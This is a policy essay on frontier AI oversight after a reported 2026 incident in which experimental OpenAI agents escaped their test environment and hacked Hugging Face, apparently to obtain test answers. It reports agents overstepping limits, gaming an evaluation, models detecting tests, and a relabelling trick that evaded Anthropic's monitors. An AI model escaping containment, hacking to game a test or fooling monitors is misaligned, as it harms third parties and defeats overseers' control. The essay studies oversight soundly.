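In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to a test. The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

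LawAI, a legal research institute, reported that by late August Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had, like OpenAI, announced serious failures to contain AI agents. The AI Security Institute's case suggests that even a government body that specialises in testing dangerous models can fail to contain them.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, had been in force for half a year, and its definition of catastrophic risk mentions both autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Yet the state decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

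The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps to explain why. A developer must report four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm (the law defines such risks by their potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident);
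- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

The agents had escaped their developer's control, but nobody reported a death or an injury. The last category comes closest to fitting because it doesn't require harm. But getting around a control doesn't necessarily involve deception, and the agents were being evaluated at the time. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive the company.

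An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack, because the late amendments also limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories. They require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline would have made no difference here because the company did not have to report the event. New York's new office could try to close this gap by regulation. This would be useful because a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a disastrous one, so a report could alert regulators before a disaster happens.

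### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, as when a factory pollutes a town's air.

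The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had publicly described its monitoring as strong and its test environments as secure. The state calls those statements misleading and says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

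The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

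In its own account on 26 August, OpenAI had acknowledged that models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. It said the July incident had not affected customer data or the operation of its products. The account preceded the lawsuit, so it does not address the allegation about internal policies. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, had asked OpenAI for comment.

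The allegation about OpenAI's own policies matters most to whether a company's promises can bind it. If the state wins on this allegation, safety promises could have legal consequences even when an incident falls outside SB 53's reporting rules. The state could compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff did, without having to persuade a judge that a particular kind of test environment is the right one. The states suing over ChatGPT's effects on users hope to make a similar comparison.

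California is seeking $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, although SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its framework. One possible reason is that SB 53's duty covers only the published framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. A company could break one of its other security policies without breaching that framework. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so California could still use the Unfair Competition Law where SB 53 did not apply.

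### Why the orders may matter more than the money

The state seeks the $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted every one of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A company with $20 billion in revenue earns that in less than eleven minutes.

But a court may count differently. It could find that many of the incidents broke no law, or that only one defendant was responsible. It could also count misleading statements instead of escapes, or count each customer whom a statement misled. If it found that one statement had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the same rate would produce $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge might well refuse to go that far, but the method of counting can matter more than the rate.

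The state also wants OpenAI to return any improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. More importantly, it asks for binding orders to stop the practices and remove the danger. A judge could, for instance, bar OpenAI from testing models with advanced hacking skills until an independent expert had approved the test environment. That might delay the company's research by weeks, which could cost far more than $400,000. Unlike a penalty, the order would also apply before the next escape.

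Such an order would give a court something like a review board's power to suspend a study, although a judge has less technical knowledge and works more slowly. OpenAI might settle before the court rules. A ruling could take years, and by then the company will probably be testing very different models.

### Does European law cover experiments?

The European Commission is also looking at the companies whose agents escaped. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

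The Commission has a stronger position than California in one respect. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds for a fine that include giving misleading information, ignoring a request for documents, and refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. A company that responded to the Commission as OpenAI allegedly responded to California could be fined up to 3% of turnover for the response itself.

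However, some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to this kind of testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so on a literal reading the Act did not cover them.

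The Commission could reply that both companies already sell models in Europe, and that an experimental version of one of those models is not necessarily a separate model. It could also argue that a company cannot properly assess the risks of a model it is about to sell if it fails to control that model during testing. The literal reading seems stronger for a new model than for an updated version of one already released. A European court may have to decide.

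The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory whose prototypes can do little harm. It fits frontier AI badly because the most capable models exist inside companies before anyone can buy them, and an agent that reaches the internet can harm strangers whether or not it is for sale. The American laws handle this better, at least on paper, because they require companies' frameworks to cover risks from internal use. But in all three states, the summaries of those risks that companies send to the government are confidential.

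### Will companies promise less?

A law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies each release four models in a year and send only two of them to outside testers. The first company's framework promises an outside test before every release, and the second's promises one "where appropriate". Although they behaved identically, the first company has broken its framework twice and could owe California $2 million, while the second has probably not broken its framework at all.

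This incentive may be fairly weak under today's penalties, because $2 million is a small sum for a large company. It would grow if a state raised the maximum penalty without setting a minimum for what companies must promise. At $100 million per violation, the first company could owe $200 million, and its lawyers would surely advise it to copy the second company's wording. Larger penalties could then make frameworks vaguer without leading to more tests.

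Several things discourage a company from writing a vague framework or weakening it later. The company must cover all ten subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. It must publish a justification for any material change, which gives journalists, customers and its own staff a chance to object. A precise framework may also help it recruit safety researchers or persuade a court that it took care.

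There is little evidence so far on whether the laws have affected companies' promises. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone does not show that the law influenced the decision. A better test would score the same companies' frameworks before and after the laws, separating precise commitments from vague ones. SaferAI's 2025 ratings could serve as a starting point, although a change in scores could also reflect competition or experience.

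The companies' support for these laws is also hard to interpret. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may want rules that bind less careful rivals, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners. Or they may have supported the bills because they found them tolerable. A company's willingness to accept a rule is weak evidence that the rule will change what it does, as was true of the trade associations that wrote environmental codes.

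### California's plan to set a minimum

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the company to set the minimum it must promise. Two days after suing OpenAI, California published recommendations for doing this in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare ways to shut down their models and have someone verify those methods. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

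It could also cap the development and use of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Under the companies' own frameworks, a company decides whether it has reached a dangerous rate of progress and what to do about it, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. California would take over part of that decision. The state would need access to unpublished evidence of the kind METR saw at Anthropic, and staff who could interpret it.

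The recommendations would also reduce the incentive to write weak promises, because a company would have to meet the state's standard however loosely it phrased its own framework. They would make better use of auditors, who could check a model's safeguards against a standard the company had not written.

California has already taken smaller steps. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The larger powers remain proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to them.

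CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it is concerned about overregulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could therefore replace the state laws with stronger national rules, or with weaker ones that leave companies free again to break their own promises.

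## What would have to stand behind a frontier AI safety norm for it to bind?

California's recommendations would let the state make decisions that AI companies now make for themselves, but somebody would have to do the checking, judging and refusing. One possible norm would bar a company from testing or releasing a dangerous model until somebody outside the company has checked its safeguards. The norm has to cover testing because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for signs of AI models deceiving their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

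### One norm and the six jobs

The norm first has to define "dangerous" and "checked." A company cannot know how dangerous a model is before testing it, so the duty has to depend on something the company can see in advance. The duty could apply to any model trained with more computing power than the developer's previous best, and to any test that switches off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking skills.

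A standards body could require that, before a hazardous test, an outsider try to get an agent's activity past the company's monitors, and that the company fix any gap the outsider finds. A METR employee did similar work in March 2026, spending three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave the activity a different label, and the monitors then missed it. A government body with technical staff would be better suited to writing these checks than the company, which has a reason to make them easy.

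To find breaches, inspectors would need access to the test plans, records of when each model ran, and the monitoring systems, and they would need to speak privately with staff. The evidence they found would often be ambiguous. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Someone therefore has to decide unclear cases, and it should not be the company or an inspector who hopes to be invited back.

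The natural penalty for skipping the check is to stop the work. Suppose inspectors notice four out of five skipped checks at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and an authority suspends the company's hazardous tests for 30 days each time. If a suspension costs the company a tenth of its revenue for that period, or about $164 million, the expected cost of skipping a check is about $130 million, compared with $100,000 for a 10% chance of California's $1 million penalty.

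An outsider can check carefully and still miss something, so someone also has to compensate the people harmed. The company must not be able to narrow its duty when that duty becomes inconvenient. It could propose a change, but the standards body would decide and publish its reasons.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to have independent auditors, as companies do for their accounts. The auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards.

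Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word, and examine the organisation as a whole. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

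An auditor at the second level could therefore check the safeguards for every hazardous test it knew about, but could not rule out a test that the company had hidden. To hide a test, though, everyone who worked on it would have to stay silent, and whistleblower laws make that silence less reliable.

AI systems also change so quickly that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when those conditions no longer hold. For instance, a finding that a test environment is secure might lapse when the company connects a new tool to it. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest, and people would examine slower-changing ones, such as how the company makes decisions.

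Auditors whom companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, but evidence from pollution control suggests this can be fixed. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Measuring emissions is much easier than judging an AI company's safeguards, but a state could pay AI auditors the same way.

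Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but that threat will be hard to carry out while only a few organisations can do the work. Several of the paper's contributors work for such organisations, which may have influenced their view of how much auditing the industry needs.

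A *compliance review* requires less of the auditor, who does not need a view on what is safe. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider review whether a company follows its own framework. The proposed versions range from minimalist to comprehensive and differ in who does the review, what the reviewer may see and how much the public learns. Reviews can start before experts agree on tests. But, as with Illinois's audits from 2028, a company whose framework did not mention outside checks could have none and still pass.

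Neither auditors nor reviewers can stop a test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them.

### Assessors with a desk in the building

Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors on site can follow up surprises and test how safeguards work together, while the company can keep sensitive information on its own laptops and in locked rooms. The METR employee who got around Anthropic's monitors said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

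The second such assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much to read that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for:

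- evaluators who are independent and control what they write
- several organisations at each company, free to disagree in public
- openness about methods, findings and the terms of access
- protection from retaliation, including secure funding
- access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors

Anthropic has gone some way towards meeting these conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a report for a Ukrainian news site. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require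 redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides whether to grant further access, and can request redactions.

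Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models, so the public might never read what an assessor under these terms learned about the next such model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. It covers models in training and in internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain the pilot's limits in public. One limit is that OpenAI must approve which employees the assessors talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't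 be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presents them as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is weaker than that pledge. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that companies voluntarily agreed on 29 September to work with "independent auditors", and that President Trump was considering a ten-person board to police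 AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the agreement as "police yourselves".

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. A bank cannot decline those examiners, and they report to an agency that can order it to change. Anthropic's arrangement lacks this compulsion, because an AI company invites its assessors and can stop inviting them. OpenAI has also written its own brief for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is reasonable, since publishing an open security hole would help attackers, but a company should not decide alone what its assessors test.

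Voluntary assessment also puts the companies that agree to it at a disadvantage. An assessor may find that a company's public statements were false, and a court could order the assessor to hand over the evidence. A company that refuses assessment avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreed procedures for redactions and court orders, and mention that exit clauses could let a company withdraw before publication. But such a clause would let companies block the reports most worth reading. Making assessments compulsory for every frontier developer would address the disadvantage better.

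Trade secrets are a more awkward problem, because an assessor could later join a rival. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. If assessors faced a similar wait, they might pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who can often move straight to a competitor.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious concerns to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. For the norm in the worked example to bind, that body would need the power to stop the test.

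### Licences for companies, models and people

Licensing gives a regulator the power to enforce a safety norm. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that self-regulation is only a first step and that governments need ways to set safety standards and secure compliance. They consider licensing frontier models as one option. California's 2026 recommendations would give the state some of a licensor's powers, including the power to order a shutdown.

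Aviation authorities certify airlines and aircraft types separately, and AI regulators could likewise license both developers and models. A developer's licence could cover how it runs hazardous tests, while a model's licence would cover its release. The example norm needs both, because a model may escape during a test, before its release review.

The FDA's rules for medical devices show how a licence for AI models might work. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. It reviews the evidence before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the regime as strong on accountability, which it defines as an overseer's ability to see what a company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences.

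The FDA also has a partial answer to the complaint that technology changes faster than rules. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer sets out in advance how a device may change after authorisation. An AI regulator could similarly approve a range of routine updates and require a new review only for changes outside that range, such as giving a model access to the open internet.

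But most of these devices are narrow systems, more than three quarters of them in radiology, and none used generative AI. A frontier model is harder to examine. Rost notes that recent models can detect evaluations and change their behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during part of its training. They also describe a model that Anthropic trained to seek rewards. It was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment.

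A regulator that relied on tests of a model's character could license a dangerous model, which is a good reason to check safeguards first. An inspector can find out whether a test machine has a route to the internet without knowing what the model would do with one. This works less well for a released model, because it has to be connected to its customers.

Licences may also protect the companies that already have them. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was the market leader, and critics suspected him of seeking this protection. A regulator can reduce the problem by licensing everyone who meets the standard and exempting developers well behind the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add only 1% to the costs of a newcomer spending $2 billion on training. The more serious danger is that incumbents will help write a standard that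 suits their own methods. The standard should therefore specify the required result, such as a test environment that agents cannot leave, and let companies choose how to achieve it.

Developers could also move abroad. A government can still require outside checks on any model sold in its market, wherever it was trained, as the FDA does with foreign drugs. This requirement covers a model's release but does little about risks during testing, since an agent that escapes from an overseas laboratory can attack an American website even if its developer sells nothing in the United States. A national licence also does little to stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights. Those cases need agreements between governments, and The Straits Times reports that Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

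A licensing system for individuals could work like the engineer's seal. Before each hazardous test, a licensed person would sign a statement that the safeguards met the standard, and could lose the licence for signing falsely. Anthropic already has a named officer who helps decide whether to go ahead, but no outside board could bar that officer from the work.

A personal licence would give an employee a reason to refuse to sign and a respectable excuse for refusing. An engineer who would lose a career by signing can say no to a chief executive more easily than one who would only feel uneasy. But the company could look for a more willing signer, and might blame whoever signed for a decision its executives had effectively made. The scheme would also need an agreed technical standard and a law that forbids the work without a signature, neither of which software licensing ever had.

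### A review board for hazardous experiments

A review board would examine a hazardous test before it began, as medical boards do with trials, and could refuse permission. For a test of hacking skills, it could ask whether the AI agents could reach the internet, who would watch them, and how quickly somebody could shut them down.

An AI board could make the same mistake as social science review boards and demand months of paperwork for harmless experiments. A frontier company may run thousands of tests a week, many of them automatically. The board would therefore need a short list of features that trigger review, like Finland's list for social science. Reasonable candidates are a model with advanced hacking skills, switched-off safeguards, a connection to outside systems, and a chance for the model to copy itself or alter its successor.

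The board could also approve test environments instead of individual tests. If a company ran 1,000 hazardous tests a month and 990 used an environment the board had already approved, the board would have to review only ten. AI researchers have not yet agreed on an equivalent of the laboratory types that biologists settled on at Asilomar, so an early board would have to rely more on judgment, and its decisions would probably be inconsistent.

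Frontier companies pay for their own research, so a funding condition like the 1966 one would not bind them. Only a law, or perhaps a major customer such as a defence department, could make them wait for a board's approval. The law should also stop a company from taking a rejected plan to a second board, since in the GAO's undercover test one careless board approved a plan that two careful ones rejected.

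### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would require a frontier AI company, like a car owner, to hold enough cover to pay for a certain amount of harm. It is the only one of these proposals meant mainly to compensate victims. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards, because its own money would be at stake.

A safer company might pay less for insurance. If an outside check cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%, the expected loss would fall from $20 million to $10 million, and the insurer could lower the premium by up to $10 million. For the company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is less than five hours' sales, so the discount would not persuade it to delay a profitable model. Being refused cover would hurt the company much more if it could not operate without insurance. The insurer would then be acting as a licensing authority, but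 it would answer to its own shareholders.

Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new, hard to describe and potentially catastrophic. They think audits could supply the data insurers need to price these risks. They also want governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover.

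Insurance pays only up to a limit. A $2 billion policy would pay for all the damage from most hacking incidents but only 2% of a $100 billion disaster. A government could promise to pay the rest, as some do for nuclear accidents, but it would be subsidising the risk unless it charged AI companies for the promise.

### Inspectors shared by rivals

Frontier companies could set up their own inspection body, like the nuclear operators' institute. Parts of such a body already exist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint pilot in early 2026 in which four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models.

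A nuclear plant can learn from a rival's safety methods without taking its customers. AI companies would be less willing to let in one another's engineers, because their training methods are a large part of what they have to sell. The inspectors would therefore have to be permanent staff, with limits on where they could work next.

Agreements between rivals can also break competition law, as the engineers' society learned in 1978. An agreement to accept inspection is legally safer than one to delay products, because it does not directly reduce what the companies sell. The members could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. But the example norm requires companies to hold back a model until it passes, and rivals who enforced that on each other might well need permission from Congress. Most of this legal problem would disappear if a government imposed the delay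 and the industry body only inspected. The body would then also have a regulator behind it, which the nuclear institute seems to need.

### Which combinations would do all six jobs?

The table compares the proposals, assuming that each works as its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Specific duties | Finding breaches | Independent judgment | Penalties | Compensation | Control over changes | In use by December 2026? |
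|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Voluntary, at low levels of assurance |
| Compliance reviews | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | At Anthropic; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Embedded assessors | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | At Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Licensing developers or models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
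| Licensing individuals | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Review board | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No board with legal power |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Industry inspection body | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Auditors, compliance reviewers and embedded assessors mainly find breaches. A company could accept all three and still have nobody who could penalise it or compensate its victims. Adding more of them gives the public better information but not much more power.

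Licensing, embedded assessors and compulsory insurance would together cover all six jobs, up to the limit of the insurance. The licensing authority would write the duties, judge breaches, suspend work and control changes to the rules. The assessors would monitor the company from inside and report to the authority, and the insurer would pay victims. A legislature that did not want a general licence could instead create a review board for hazardous tests, assign auditors to check models before release, and let courts impose fines and issue orders. With compulsory insurance, these measures would also cover all six jobs, but a court might take years to settle a dispute that a licensing authority could settle in days.

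Under the first combination, OpenAI would have had to describe its July hacking test to the authority beforehand, and assessors would have tried to get out of the test environment. If they had found the vulnerability that the agents later used, the authority would have refused permission until OpenAI fixed it. They might have missed it, since the models were skilled at hacking and even the UK's AI Security Institute has failed to contain agents. But the delay might also have spared OpenAI some losses, since Charnock and colleagues quote its statement that the attack "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

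Both combinations depend on scarce experts. One organization, METR, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if governments in California, New York and Brussels all hired such experts, they would be competing with the companies for the same few hundred people. Making checks compulsory before there are enough assessors would lead to long queues or careless approvals. A legislature could start with the two or three developers whose models are most capable, require only the tests for the most serious hazards, and widen the duty as more people learn the work.

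The embedded pilots will at least show how much companies let outsiders see when no law requires it. Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its six-week pilot ends in January 2027, and a legislator drafting a right of access could start from the list of refusals.
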